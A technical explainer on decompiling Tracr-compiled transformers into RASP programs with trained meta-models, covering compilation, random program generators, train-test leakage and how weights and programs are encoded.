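# Training meta-models to decompile transformers into programs

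## Programs, compiled transformers and the task of reading them back

Decompiling a neural network means recovering, from its weights (numerical parameters), a program that carries out the same computation. The term comes from software engineering, where a compiler turns human-readable source code into machine code and a decompiler tries to reverse the process. For transformers, the type of network behind today's large language models, a compiler called Tracr has existed since 2023. It converts a short program into the weights of a transformer that runs it. A few researchers have since trained a second neural network to recover the program from the weights. They hope that such a network could eventually interpret transformers that were trained in the ordinary way instead of compiled from a known program.

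### What a transformer computes

A transformer receives a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words in a language model and mostly single letters in the examples below. An embedding step turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that also encodes the token's position. The network then keeps one such vector per position, called the residual stream. Every layer reads from the residual stream and adds its output to it, so later layers can use the results of earlier ones.

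Two sorts of layer alternate. Attention layers move information between positions. Each contains one or more attention heads, and Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, describe a head by two matrices:

```
A      = softmax(x · W_QK · xᵀ)
output = A · x · W_OV
```

Here `x` is the residual stream, written as a table with one row per position and one column per direction (one coordinate of the vector). The product inside the softmax gives a score for every pair of positions, and the softmax converts each row of scores into positive weights that sum to one. The row for a given position (the query) determines how much that position takes from each position in the sequence (the keys). `W_OV` determines which directions the head copies from and which it writes to. The head's output is always a weighted average over positions, so a head cannot add values up by itself. The histogram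 example below depends on this restriction.

The other kind of layer is the multi-layer perceptron, or MLP. It computes `ReLU(x · W1) · W2` separately for the vector x at each position, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. With enough hidden units, an MLP can approximate practically any function of its input vector.

### Why a program would help

Mechanistic interpretability tries to reverse engineer trained transformers, whose matrices carry no labels, and most of this work is still done by hand. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) describes two approaches. In the first, researchers propose candidate algorithms for a task and try to align one with the network. The proposals are ad hoc, and for a complex task it may be unclear what a plausible candidate would look like. In the second, researchers isolate the circuit, the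 small part of the network that drives a behaviour, and then work out what its components do, which typically takes a great deal of manual effort. *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers* (Thurnherr and Riesen, 2024) adds that nobody could feasibly translate billions of weights into readable descriptions by hand, even knowing how. Thurnherr and Riesen worry that systems nobody can interpret may have unacceptable failure modes that are discovered only after deployment.

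It is hard to tell whether an explanation of a trained network is right, because there is seldom a known answer to compare it with. Lindner and colleagues give the example of induction heads, attention heads that earlier work had credited with much of a model's ability to learn from its context. A later analysis found that this hypothesis needed modifying even for small attention-only transformers. Sun and Toneva point to a further difficulty, citing a 2025 result that algorithms and circuits have a many-to-many relation, so an explanation that fits may be only one of several that do.

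Compiled transformers were created to give interpretability researchers a known answer to check their methods against. In the Tracr paper, Lindner and colleagues at Google DeepMind compare current interpretability research to designing a microscope lens without ever pointing it at a known shape. If a transformer's weights are compiled from a program, researchers can run an interpretability method on them and compare its account with the program. The program can also serve as a training label for decompiling, a use the Tracr paper did not pursue, and a compiler can produce a labelled example from each available program.

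### RASP and its five operations

Tracr compiles programs written in RASP, the Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language. *Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) proposed RASP as an abstract model of what transformers can compute. Finite automata already provided such a model for recurrent neural networks, but transformers had lacked one.

A RASP program handles only sequences as long as the input and selectors, which are square tables with a row and a column for each position. Every program starts from two built-in sequences, `tokens` and `indices`. For the input "hello", `tokens` is [h, e, l, l, o] and `indices` is [0, 1, 2, 3, 4]. A program cannot contain loops whose length depends on the input, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers.

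In the version that Tracr uses, which is embedded in Python, five operations build everything else.

| Operation | What it computes | Example | Part of the transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Select(keys, queries, predicate) | A table with 1 in row *i*, column *j* wherever the predicate holds between key *j* and query *i*, and 0 elsewhere | Keys [0, 1, 2], queries [1, 0, 2], predicate "<": rows [1, 0, 0], [0, 0, 0], [1, 1, 0] | The pattern of an attention head (`W_QK`) |
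| Aggregate(selector, values) | For each row, the mean of the values in the selected columns; a default such as 0 if the row selects nothing | The selector above with values [10, 20, 30]: [10, 0, 15] | The rest of that head (`W_OV`) |
| SelectorWidth(selector) | For each row, the number of 1s | The selector above: [1, 0, 2] | A head followed by an MLP |
| Map(f, sequence) | The function *f* applied to each element | Tripling [0, 1, 2, 3, 4]: [0, 3, 6, 9, 12] | An MLP |
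| SequenceMap(f, sequence, sequence) | A two-argument function applied position by position | Adding [1, 2, 3] and [4, 5, 6]: [5, 7, 9] | An MLP |

Select never appears alone in the weights, because it only supplies an attention pattern, which another operation must use before anything reaches the residual stream. Sources disagree slightly about whether Aggregate needs an MLP as well as a head. *Inverse Tracr* (Baker, 2023), a Cambridge master's thesis that presents one of the two decompilers discussed below, lists both, with the MLP finishing the averaging and putting the result in its place. But one of the models that Lindner and colleagues walk through computes, at each position, the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". Its head writes the finished fraction directly into the residual stream and the MLP after it does nothing, so a head is enough at least for that program.

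Weiss and colleagues show how to write SelectorWidth with select, aggregate and elementwise arithmetic, but Tracr treats it as a primitive because a special token allows a more efficient construction.

Original RASP lets a programmer join selectors with "and" or "or", but Tracr forbids this except in simple cases. Adding the score tables for A and B does not produce "A or B" in a single head, because the sum is 2 where both conditions hold and 1 where only one does, and a sharp softmax then gives all the weight to the 2s. Lindner and colleagues prove that no other choice of scores solves this for two general selectors on separate variables. A programmer can get the same effect by first building a sequence of pairs and selecting on that, but this makes the residual stream much wider. Tracr leaves that rewriting to the programmer, partly so that each selector in a program still matches one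 head in the model, which helps anyone trying to read the program back.

### The histogram of "hello"

A short program shows all the parts at work. For each letter of the input it returns how often that letter occurs, so "hello" should give [1, 1, 2, 2, 1]. In RASP it takes two lines, and DeepMind includes it in the library of examples that comes with Tracr:

```
same_tok = Select(tokens, tokens, ==)
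hist     = SelectorWidth(same_tok)
```

The first line builds a table that has a 1 wherever the letter of the row equals the letter of the column. Each row has a 1 on the diagonal, and the two rows for "l" have a further 1 where they meet each other's column. Counting the 1s row by row gives the answer. As a graph, the program is a single chain:

```
tokens → same_tok → hist
```

In the compiled transformer, Tracr assigns a named direction in the residual stream to each value a variable can take. This program has directions `tokens:h`, `tokens:e`, `tokens:l` and `tokens:o` for the tokens, `indices:0`, `indices:1` and so on for the positions, and `hist:1`, `hist:2` and so on for the possible counts. The count directions start at zero. The encoding is one-hot, so at the position of the "e", `tokens:e` holds 1 and the other token directions hold 0. A direction called `one` holds 1 at every position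 and supplies constants. Tracr also requires every input to begin with an extra beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token, which has its own direction.

The attention head has to reproduce `same_tok`. Its score matrix has a 1 where the query and key directions for the same letter meet, such as `tokens:l` with `tokens:l`, so equal letters score 1 and unequal letters score 0. Tracr also gives BOS a score of 1 and multiplies all scores by 100. After the softmax, unselected positions get almost no weight, and the selected positions and BOS share the rest equally.

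The head averages the value along the direction that marks BOS, which is 1 at the first position and 0 at all others. If a letter occurs *w* times, its row spreads the weight over *w* + 1 positions, only one of which has the value 1, so the average is *x* = 1/(1 + *w*).

| Query | BOS | h | e | l | l | o | Head's output *x* | Count, 1/*x* − 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| h | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1 |
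| e | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1 |
| l | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 2 |
| l | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 2 |
| o | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |

The extra BOS token therefore lets attention, which can only average, compute a count. BOS also serves as a fallback in heads that implement Aggregate. RASP allows a row that selects nothing, but softmax weights always sum to one, so without a fallback an empty row would produce an average over the whole sequence. Tracr gives BOS a score of 1/2 in these heads. After the multiplication by 100, that score is far below any selected position's and far above any unselected position's, so BOS takes the weight only when no other position is selected.

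The residual stream now contains 1/2 or 1/3, and the MLP has to convert this to 1 or 2 in one-hot form. The compiler can list in advance every value that the head can produce (1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on), so it can place a cut-off between each neighbouring pair and use the MLP to sort values into bins. Baker plotted this model's matrices one by one and found that the first layer multiplies the head's output by a row of 100s and adds biases ranging from −15 to −75. These biases fit cut-offs halfway between neighbouring values, multiplied by −100. For example, the midpoint of 1 and 1/2 is 0.75, and that of 1/6 and 1/7 is about 0.155.

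The hidden units work in pairs. Both units of a pair begin to rise at nearly the same cut-off, so their difference is a step, zero below the cut-off and constant above it. The second layer of the MLP adds and subtracts these steps, and in Baker's plot its weights form a checkerboard of alternating signs. A step at 0.417 minus a step at 0.75 gives a signal only when the input is 1/2, which goes to `hist:1`. A step at 0.292 minus the one at 0.417 gives a signal only for 1/3, which goes to `hist:2`. At both positions of the letter "l", `hist:2` holds 1, and the output stage produces [1, 1, 2, 2, 1].

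### How Tracr gets from program to weights

Weiss and colleagues had worked out how many layers and heads a given RASP program needs, but their paper did not cover the weights. According to DeepMind's documentation, Tracr sets the weights without gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment by which networks are normally trained. Lindner and colleagues divide Tracr's process into six steps.

1. Tracr traces the program into a graph with one node per operation. `tokens` and `indices` are the sources and the program's output is the end point.
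2. It works out which values each node can take. The vocabulary is finite and the input has a maximum length, so the set is always finite. The method is a heuristic that may include values which never occur in practice.
3. It translates each node separately into an MLP or an attention head, drawing on a library of hand-designed blocks. An MLP with one-hot inputs and outputs is a lookup table; one with numerical inputs and outputs approximates the function piece by piece. Tracr also simplifies the program a little here, for instance by merging consecutive elementwise operations into one.
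4. It assigns the blocks to layers. The longest path from the input to a node limits where the node can go, and further heuristics put blocks that can run in parallel into the same layer. The allocation is always correct and sometimes larger than it need be.
5. It builds the residual stream by giving every variable its own set of directions, reserved for that variable through the whole network, and stacks the blocks into a model.
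6. It assembles the actual weight matrices. Parallel heads become one attention layer and parallel MLPs one MLP layer, and Tracr splits each head's two matrices into the four (query, key, value and output) that standard transformer code expects.

Until the last step, the model is represented in Craft, an intermediate language that serves as the assembly code and in which the directions still have names. The finished matrices are plain arrays of numbers. They fit any standard decoder-only transformer, the design most language models use, provided it omits layer normalisation, a rescaling step that real models nearly always include.

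The histogram program fits this architecture exactly, with one attention layer and then one MLP. Others fit less neatly. For example, the program for the fraction of "x" tokens needs an MLP first, to mark the positions that hold an "x", and then an attention head. Tracr's models always begin with attention, so the compiled version has four layers, and the first and last do nothing. Its residual stream has 14 directions, and 12 of them only hold the input.

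Longer programs chain these pieces. To sort a list of distinct numbers, a first selector marks the numbers smaller than each number. SelectorWidth counts them, and the count is the position where the number belongs. For [3, 1, 2], the counts are [2, 0, 1]. A second selector matches these target positions against `indices`, and Aggregate moves each number to its place. The second head uses the counts, so it has to sit in a later layer than the first. The order of the layers in compiled weights therefore preserves part of the order of the program, and the directions that blocks read and write show which earlier results each block depends on.

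Both regularities are much stronger than anything in a normally trained network, where the weights are dense and there may be no direction that represents a single variable.

### Weights in, program out

The inverse task can now be stated exactly. Write C for the compiler, P for a RASP program and θ for the full set of weights that C produces from it:

```
compiling:    θ = C(P)
decompiling:  given θ alone, produce P
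```

A meta-model is a neural network that takes the weights of another network, the base model, as its input. Bau Lab's *Exploring Automated Weight Space Interpretability* uses the same terms and notes that most earlier work of this sort had modest targets, such as predicting a base model's accuracy or the settings used to train it. For decompiling, the base model is a transformer that runs a RASP program, and the meta-model writes out that program one symbol at a time. Its only input is the base model's weights θ, with no example inputs, outputs or activations. It is trained on pairs (C(P), P) for many programs P and tested on held-out programs.

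Producing P requires slightly more information than the weights contain. Step 3 of the compilation can merge two consecutive Maps into one, and θ then no longer shows that there were two. Thurnherr and Riesen similarly note that the inputs of their transformers range over so small a space that two different programs may compile to identical weights, in which case several answers are correct. A sensible score has to allow for this, and the published scores differ greatly depending on whether an answer must match the original text or only behave the same.

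A programmer could also write a decompiler by hand, because Tracr is deterministic and builds its models from a fixed library of blocks. The decompiler would recognise each block and print the matching line of RASP. Baker rejected this option because such a decompiler would work only on Tracr's output, and nobody needs help understanding a model they have just compiled. He argued that a trained, approximate decompiler would be much easier to extend towards models trained in the usual way. The case for the whole approach depends on that argument, which cannot be tested on compiled weights alone.

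The first attempts date from 2023, when Lauro Langosco and colleagues used meta-models both to detect hidden backdoors in image models and to generate RASP programs from weights. Baker, whom Langosco co-supervised, finished his thesis on the second problem that September. Thurnherr and Riesen, at the University of Bern, followed in 2024 with a decompiler called TraDe. Other groups have sought programs without training a meta-model. Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023) trained transformers under constraints that allow a direct translation into code. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, February 2026) presents a method for extracting RASP programs from small transformers trained in the ordinary way.

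## Generating programs and compiling them into training pairs

A meta-model needs a very large number of labelled examples, and people have written few RASP programs. Thurnherr and Riesen, and separately Baker, therefore built generators that write random programs, and ran Tracr on those programs to get the matching weights. A generator cannot combine operations in any order, because each operation accepts only certain types of input. An Aggregate, for example, can only come after a Select.

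### A pool that grows and then shrinks

Thurnherr and Riesen's generator starts with a pool of available variables containing only `tokens` and `indices`, then repeats three steps.

1. It picks one of the five RASP operations at random. The odds follow how often each operation appears in a collection of hand-written programs.
2. It fills each argument with a random variable of the right type from the pool. Functions such as "add" or "is less than" come from separate fixed lists. If the pool has nothing suitable, the generator picks another operation, and if no operation fits, it starts the whole program again.
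3. It adds the result to the pool as a new variable.

In the first phase, used variables stay in the pool, so the pool grows by one with every line. The second phase begins once the number of new variables passes a set limit. The generator then removes each variable as soon as an operation uses it. Most operations take two variables and return one, so the pool shrinks. The program is complete when only one variable, the output, remains.

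The table below traces the generator by hand with a limit of one, so the second phase starts after two lines. Suppose the first random pick is SelectorWidth. The pool has no selector yet, so the generator drops that pick and tries Select. The last column gives each variable's value for the input [3, 1, 2].

| Phase | New line | Pool afterwards | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growing | `v1 = Select(tokens, tokens, <)` | tokens, indices, v1 | rows [0, 1, 1], [0, 0, 0], [0, 1, 0] |
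| Growing | `v2 = SelectorWidth(v1)` | tokens, indices, v1, v2 | [2, 0, 1] |
| Shrinking | `v3 = Select(v2, indices, ==)` | tokens, v1, v3 | rows [0, 1, 0], [0, 0, 1], [1, 0, 0] |
| Shrinking | `v4 = Aggregate(v3, tokens)` | v1, v4 | [1, 2, 3] |
| Shrinking | `v5 = SelectorWidth(v1)` | v4, v5 | [2, 0, 1] |
| Shrinking | `v6 = SequenceMap(+, v4, v5)` | v6 | [3, 2, 4] |

The first four lines happen to be the sorting program from the previous section. The last two add a rank to each sorted number, which gives a useless result. Line 5 repeats line 2 because line 3 had already removed `v2` from the pool, whereas a person would have reused `v2`.

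The shrinking phase guarantees that every line contributes to the output, since a variable leaves the pool only when a later line uses it. Both `tokens` and `indices` must leave the pool before the program can end, so the algorithm as published cannot produce the histogram program, which never uses `indices`. A growing phase of *k* lines leaves *k* + 2 variables in the pool, and each later line shrinks the pool by at most one variable, so the program needs at least 2*k* + 1 lines. Two growing lines give a minimum of five, the length of the shortest programs in the dataset.

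### Sampling first and pruning afterwards

Baker's generator adds a set number of operations without trying to converge, then deletes the useless ones at the end. Variables never go out of scope. The generator distinguishes numerical from categorical variables because the same function can behave differently on each. For example, 1 + 1 is 2 for numbers, but '1' + '1' is '11' for strings.

A Map usually needs a constant as well as a variable, and a badly chosen constant makes the line useless. If the values run from 1 to 5, the test x < 6 is always true. Baker therefore draws constants from the same range as the program's inputs, which makes a test such as x < 3 more likely, and occasionally adds noise to numerical ones. But earlier lines can shift the range. After a line that adds 3, the values run from 4 to 8, so x < 6 separates them and x < 3 is always false. Baker wanted to track the range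 of every variable but ran out of time.

Random sampling leaves many variables that no later line uses. Baker reduces their number by favouring recent variables as arguments, with weights that follow the rule

```
w(n) = 2·w(n−1) − w(n−2) + 1
```

For instance, if the first two weights are 1 and 2, the next three are 4, 7 and 11, so the newest of five variables has an 11 in 25 chance of being chosen. When sampling ends, the generator finds the longest chain of operations that starts from `tokens` or `indices`, uses its last variable as the output, and deletes every line that does not contribute to it. The remaining program is on average 30% shorter than the requested length. Baker discards programs that are too short and samples again. This is practical because generating a program takes about 10 milliseconds, including retries.

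### Programs that fail the checks

Thurnherr and Riesen run each generated program on test inputs and through Tracr's validator, and reject the many that fail.

Tracr throws an error on some valid programs. Baker traced one such error to attention heads whose value matrix is larger than their key and query matrices, which makes the last compilation step crash. He fixed the bug in his own copy of Tracr and worked with the Tracr team on a fix in theirs.

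Other programs take too long to compile. Thurnherr and Riesen found that most programs compile in less than a second, but one with several SequenceMaps could take minutes, so they reject any program with more than two. The slowdown probably comes from Tracr's lookup tables, which need an entry for every pair of input values. Multiplying two variables that range from 1 to 10 takes 100 entries and can give 42 different products. Multiplying two of those products takes 1,764 entries, and a third SequenceMap may have to handle a far larger set of values.

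They also reject programs above 15 lines, or 60 program tokens, to keep the meta-model's output short.

Their last rule concerns programs that average non-categorical values with a selector wider than one, meaning that some row selects more than one position. Tracr compiles these incorrectly, so the transformer would not match its label. Their wording seems too broad, because Lindner and colleagues' main example, the program for the fraction of "x" tokens, averages a numerical variable over all earlier positions and compiles correctly. That variable is always 0 or 1, and Thurnherr and Riesen also mention that Aggregate cannot process sequences of fractional numbers, so the real restriction may be on averaging fractional values.

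Baker put no limit on SequenceMap and used the clock. Programs with 30 instructions took about 200 milliseconds to compile on average, but some took up to 15 seconds, some never finished, and in rare cases the compiler asked for far more memory than the machine had. He fitted a curve to the upper quartile of compile times, the time that a quarter of programs exceed, with *L* the number of instructions:

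```
t = 0.2 + (L/18)⁴ seconds
```

This gives about 0.7 seconds for 15 instructions and 7.9 seconds for 30. The figure for 30 is hard to reconcile with an average of 200 milliseconds, because if a quarter of programs took 7.9 seconds or longer, the average would be at least about 2 seconds. The formula only set the first time limit. After that, a script stopped every compilation that had run longer than 60% of the previous ones, regardless of program length or machine speed, so about 40% of programs were dropped.

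Both sets of rules narrow what a meta-model can learn. The programs Baker lost were the slow ones, so programs with large lookup tables are presumably rarer in his data than in his generator's output. Thurnherr and Riesen's data has no programs with three SequenceMaps.

### Size and cost of the datasets

| | Thurnherr and Riesen | Baker |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs | About 533,000 | 300,000 at first, then about 900,000 |
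| Program length | 5 to 12 lines | Up to 15 lines |
| Held-out programs | 28,000 for choosing settings, 1,000 generated separately for the final test | A validation set a tenth the size of the training set |

Baker enlarged his dataset because the meta-models overfitted, improving on the training programs while getting worse on the validation programs. With 300,000 pairs, both model sizes he tried overfitted. Slight overfitting remained with 900,000 pairs and stopped only when he also let the programs take numbers as input, not just categorical values. He had no separate test set, so he reported scores on the same validation set he had used to choose the model size, which tends to make scores a little too favourable.

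Baker produced 55 compiled pairs per second on a machine with 12 threads, so 800,000 pairs take about four hours. Compressed and distilled pairs took minutes of processor time each, and his datasets of those are much smaller.

### Programs that always return the same thing

Baker reports that his generator often produces programs that give the same output for every input, especially when the programs are long. He calls this high entropy, though constant output would usually be called low entropy.

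One of the two sample programs in his thesis has nearly this fault. Its second line subtracts `tokens` from itself, which gives zero at every position. The fourth line applies a function to those zeros, and the last line averages the result. The other lines work only with positions. So the numbers in the input don't affect the output, which at each position is either one fixed value or the default that Aggregate returns when a row selects nothing.

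Baker did not consider this a serious problem, because he wanted the meta-model to recover the program line by line and cared less about what the whole program returns. That is reasonable when the score compares lines, but not when it compares behaviour, because all programs that always return 0 are functionally equivalent and a meta-model can match one without recovering the algorithm in the weights. He suggests a generator that tracks each variable's possible values, as Tracr does when it compiles, and picks functions that keep the outputs varied.

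### Programs that share weights, behaviour or code

Different programs can compile to identical weights partly because Tracr's lookup tables cover only the values a variable can take, so two functions that agree on those values produce the same table. Thurnherr and Riesen give the example of the absolute value and a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Both leave a count unchanged, because a count is never negative.

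Such coincidences are common when variables have few values. Baker's list contains six comparisons (<, ≤, >, ≥, = and ≠). For a variable that ranges from 1 to 5, combining these with the constants 1 to 5 gives 30 expressions but only 16 different tables, two of them constant. When several expressions share a table, a meta-model cannot determine from the table which one the source program contained. The best it can do is output the one that was most frequent in its training data, which limits the share of exact matches that any decompiler can reach.

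Thurnherr and Riesen ran 10,000 of their programs on 1,000 input sequences each. About 60% gave the same outputs as at least one other program, but only about 5% had code identical to another program's. The 5% includes only exact matches between code strings, so it misses programs that differ only in layout. For example, swapping lines 4 and 5 of the program in the table above would not change the computation, but the two versions would count as different.

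Thurnherr and Riesen generated their 1,000 test programs independently of the training data but with the same generator, so some may duplicate training programs. They describe no step that removes duplicates. A duplicate is a leak, because Tracr always compiles the same program to the same weights, and the meta-model may have seen both those weights and the program during training.

The 5% figure probably understates how often this happens, because it comes from comparing programs within a sample of 10,000, and the training set is 53 times larger. A program that the generator produces once in a million draws has about a 1% chance of appearing in 10,000 draws, but about a 41% chance of appearing in 533,000. If the test programs came from the same generator with the same settings, more than 5% of them should have an exact copy in the training data, and more than 60% should share their behaviour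 with a training program. The exact percentages depend on how many rare programs the generator can produce, which nobody has published.

Baker aimed for unique programs but does not describe a check for duplicates either. His meta-models overfit, which is some reassurance, because they would have done about equally well on the training and validation programs if most of the validation programs had been copies.

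Shared behaviour between training and test programs is a weaker leak than shared code, because two programs can return the same outputs by very different methods. Sun and Toneva wrote six RASP programs that detect whether a list of ten numbers is a permutation of 1 to 10. Four sort the list first and two count. They made 100 variants of each compiled transformer and compared the models' internal representations. On their scale, where 1 means that two groups of models have indistinguishable representations, the sorting programs scored 0.43 on average when compared with one another and 0.01 when compared with the counting programs. Decompiling a counting program is therefore still a real test for a meta-model trained on a sorting program.

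If many training programs behave alike, a meta-model can learn to write one common program from that group whenever the weights look roughly familiar, and its output will be scored as functionally equivalent. To rule this out, researchers would need to report a baseline, such as the share of test programs that behave like the most common program in the training data.

### Splitting the data so that test programs are new

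A stricter split would use four steps.

1. Put every program into one standard form, so that two listings of the same computation become identical. Baker already does most of this. He sorts the lines by how many operations separate them from the input and breaks ties alphabetically. The standard form should also merge consecutive Maps, because Tracr merges them.
2. Compile the programs and group those with identical weights. Keep one program from each group, or accept any member as a correct answer.
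3. Run all programs on the same fixed inputs, group those with identical outputs, and assign each whole group either to training or to testing.
4. Remove the programs with constant output, or report their scores separately.

Step 3 groups a few programs that differ only on inputs outside the fixed set, which is harmless because it only makes the split stricter. However, step 3 also excludes some fair tests, such as a counting solution to a task when the training data contains only sorting solutions to it. Researchers who want to know whether a meta-model can recognise a new algorithm for a known task should therefore run a second test, with step 2 in place of step 3.

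Even then, a test program may be a training program with one function changed. Bau Lab's work on reading properties from weights focuses on kinds of generalisation beyond the standard train-test split. For decompiling, that could mean training on programs of up to eight lines and testing on longer ones, or holding out every program in which a SelectorWidth feeds a SequenceMap. These tests would show whether a meta-model has learned to read operations separately, as it would have to for any program outside its generator's range.

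### Programs written by people and language models

Random programs also differ from the ones people write. In *TracrBench*, Thurnherr and Scheurer (2024) object that both decompiling projects, one of them Thurnherr's own, built their programs by recombining a few elementary operations, and that the resulting models are often hard to decipher and do not correspond to realistic algorithms. The pool generator chooses operations as often as people do, but this does not solve the problem, because whether a program is sensible depends on how its operations fit together.

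TracrBench is their alternative, a set of 121 programs for tasks that they selected by hand, mostly from suggestions by language models. GPT-4 wrote 49 of the programs correctly and the researchers wrote the other 72. Each program had to pass five checks:

1. It runs without errors.
2. It gives the right output on 1,000 inputs, which an ordinary Python function for the same task supplies along with the answers.
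3. It passes Tracr's validator.
4. It compiles without errors such as a division by zero.
5. The compiled transformer gives the right output on the same 1,000 inputs.

The last check tests the pair itself, whereas Thurnherr and Riesen's generator relied on running the program and on the validator. It would take little compute to run on any large dataset, and it would catch every compiler fault that shows up on ordinary inputs, including faults nobody has thought to write a rule for.

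Most TracrBench programs contain 3 to 10 RASP functions, counting each use of `tokens` and `indices`, but the longest has 43. The largest transformer has 2.7 million parameters. The set is much too small to train a meta-model. Thurnherr and Scheurer intend it for testing interpretability methods and advise against developing methods on it, because it is small and Tracr's weights are very unlike trained ones.

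In 2024, language models were not yet good enough at RASP to write enough realistic programs for training. GPT-4 Turbo, with 20 example programs in its prompt and up to five attempts per task, solved 57 of 101 test tasks in RASP, mostly the easy ones. It solved 96% of the same tasks in Python. Thurnherr and Scheurer attributed the gap to the small amount of RASP in the training data and expected it to close as models improved. Today's models are much better at programming, and the automatic checks would filter out most of their mistakes, so they may now be able to write a realistic training set of useful size.

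TracrBench could already test a decompiler trained on random programs, since any overlap with the training data would be accidental, but the fixed lists of functions limit which programs the decompiler can write. For example, one task is to replace each element with 0 or 1 depending on whether its position is even or odd. The obvious solution is a single Map that takes the remainder of `indices` after division by 2. Baker's list of functions has comparisons, addition, subtraction, multiplication and logical operations but no remainder, so his meta-model could not write that line however well it read the weights.

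## Encoding the weights and the program for the meta-model

A decompiler's list of functions and the encoding of its input weights and output program both limit what it can write. Thurnherr and Riesen used a transformer as the meta-model, and so did Baker. A transformer reads a sequence of tokens, each a vector of fixed length, but a base model's weights are matrices of different sizes, so both projects had to choose how to arrange the matrices into tokens.

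### Weights as a sequence of tokens

Thurnherr and Riesen make one token from each weight matrix. They flatten the matrix into a list of numbers and attach a short vector that encodes the matrix's shape, its layer and head, and its role (embedding, MLP, query, key or value). They then pad the shorter lists with zeros so that all tokens have the same length. Each of their compiled transformers becomes 8 to 42 tokens.

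The largest matrix determines the length of every token. Thurnherr explains in *Decompiling Tracr Transformers*, his account of the project, that a small minority of programs compiled to huge models. He generated about 10% more programs than he needed and threw away the largest tenth.

Baker cuts each matrix or bias vector into chunks of up to 512 weights and makes each chunk a token. Each token also contains a one-hot code for the parameter type and a flag that is 1 only in a parameter's last chunk. The tokens follow the order in which the base model uses the weights. Baker also tried adding a summary of the whole architecture, with a 0 for each attention block and a 1 for each MLP block.

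The table shows what happens to a matrix with 30 rows and 40 columns, if both methods flatten it row by row.

| | One token per matrix | Chunks of 512 |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 1 | 3 |
| Weights in each | 1,200, then zeros up to the fixed length of about 2,000 | 512, 512 and 176 |
| Information attached | Shape, layer, head, role | Type, end flag (0, 0, 1), architecture summary |
| Main losses | The grid; any matrix above the fixed length | The grid; the shape; rows cut in the middle |

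In the single long token, entry 200 is the last weight of row 5. If the matrix were 50 columns wide, it would be the last weight of row 4, so the meta-model needs the attached shape to determine which direction a weight belongs to. Baker's first chunk ends 32 weights into row 13, so entry 200 of the second chunk is column 32 of row 18. His tokens do not include the shape, so the meta-model has to infer where rows begin from the number of chunks and from patterns in the weights. However, his scheme has no upper limit on matrix size and needs less padding.

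Thurnherr and Riesen also tried using one token per layer, and flattening all the weights together and cutting them into equal pieces. One token per matrix did best in early experiments, but only by a small margin. Thurnherr writes that he spent more than a month on other tokenisations and architectures without any reliable gain. Enlarging the dataset and removing wrongly compiled models did help. Baker reports no comparison of layouts.

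Earlier work on predicting simpler properties from weights found larger differences between layouts. *Pre-training Meta-models for Interpretability* (Dordevic, 2023), another Cambridge thesis that Langosco co-supervised, reviews this work. Schürholt and colleagues found that using one token for all of a neuron's weights worked better than one token per weight and took less memory. Peebles and colleagues used one token per layer and found it useful to split large layers. These studies used trained networks, and the layout may matter less for compiled weights because their patterns are simple. Thurnherr describes lines and triangles in matrices that are otherwise mostly zeros.

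### Programs as lines with fixed slots

Thurnherr and Riesen encode each line of a RASP program as four tokens, one for the operation and three for its inputs. This way the meta-model doesn't have to learn which strings are valid code, as it would if it wrote RASP as ordinary text. Each token is one of 32 numbers. The number 31 means "empty", and the meaning of the others depends on where they appear. For example, the number after SequenceMap is a position in the list of two-argument functions. Results don't need names, because other lines can refer to a line by its position.

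Baker uses five tokens per line and adds the name of the variable that the line returns. He fills unused slots with "NA". The histogram program from the first section looks like this in both schemes, assuming that the four-token version puts the predicate first:

| Line | Four tokens | Five tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Select, ==, tokens, tokens | Select, ==, tokens, tokens, v1 |
| 2 | SelectorWidth, v1, empty, empty | SelectorWidth, v1, NA, NA, v2 |

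(The thesis prints Aggregate in the second line of this example, an evident slip for SelectorWidth.)

Each of Baker's slots has its own list of options, which keeps the output small. If any of the 53 + L tokens could appear in any slot, where L is the maximum number of lines, the network would need 5 × (53 + L) output values per line, or 340 for 15 lines. With separate lists it needs 5 values for the operation, 48 + L for each of the three arguments and L for the returned variable, a total of 149 + 4L, or 209 for 15 lines. The thesis gives 149 + 3L, which seems to leave out the L values for one slot.

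Baker sorts the arguments in each line so that it can be written only one way. Functions come first, then predicates, then variables, sorted alphabetically within each group. This works for addition, where order does not matter, and for Aggregate, where one input is a selector and the other a sequence. It is a problem for Select, because swapping the keys and queries flips the table along its diagonal. For example, the sorting program from the previous section contains `Select(v2, indices, ==)`. Alphabetical order would put `indices` first, and if a reader then took the first variable to be the keys, the program would turn [3, 1, 2] into [2, 3, 1] instead of [1, 2, 3]. All the Select lines in his two sample programs have their variables in alphabetical order, but he may have made an exception elsewhere, since he lists a wrong argument order in a Select as one of the meta-model's mistakes.

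Constants also seem to be missing. Baker says that an argument is a function, a predicate or a variable, and the Map lines in his sample programs show no constant, although his generator supplies one. A reader of the recovered line would then know that the program compares a variable with some number, but not which number.

Neither format guarantees a valid program. The meta-model can still put a sequence where a selector belongs. Baker suggests checking each output automatically and replacing an invalid token with the next most likely one, which would take very little computation, but he did not have time to build it.

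### Choosing one order for the lines

A RASP program is a graph, and the same graph usually has several valid listings. In this example, the third line does not depend on the first two:

```
v1 = Select(tokens, tokens, ==)
v2 = SelectorWidth(v1)
v3 = Map(f, indices)
v4 = SequenceMap(+, v2, v3)
```

The Map can come first, second or third without changing the result. A meta-model that puts it first is correct, but a line-by-line comparison with this listing would count three of the four lines as wrong.

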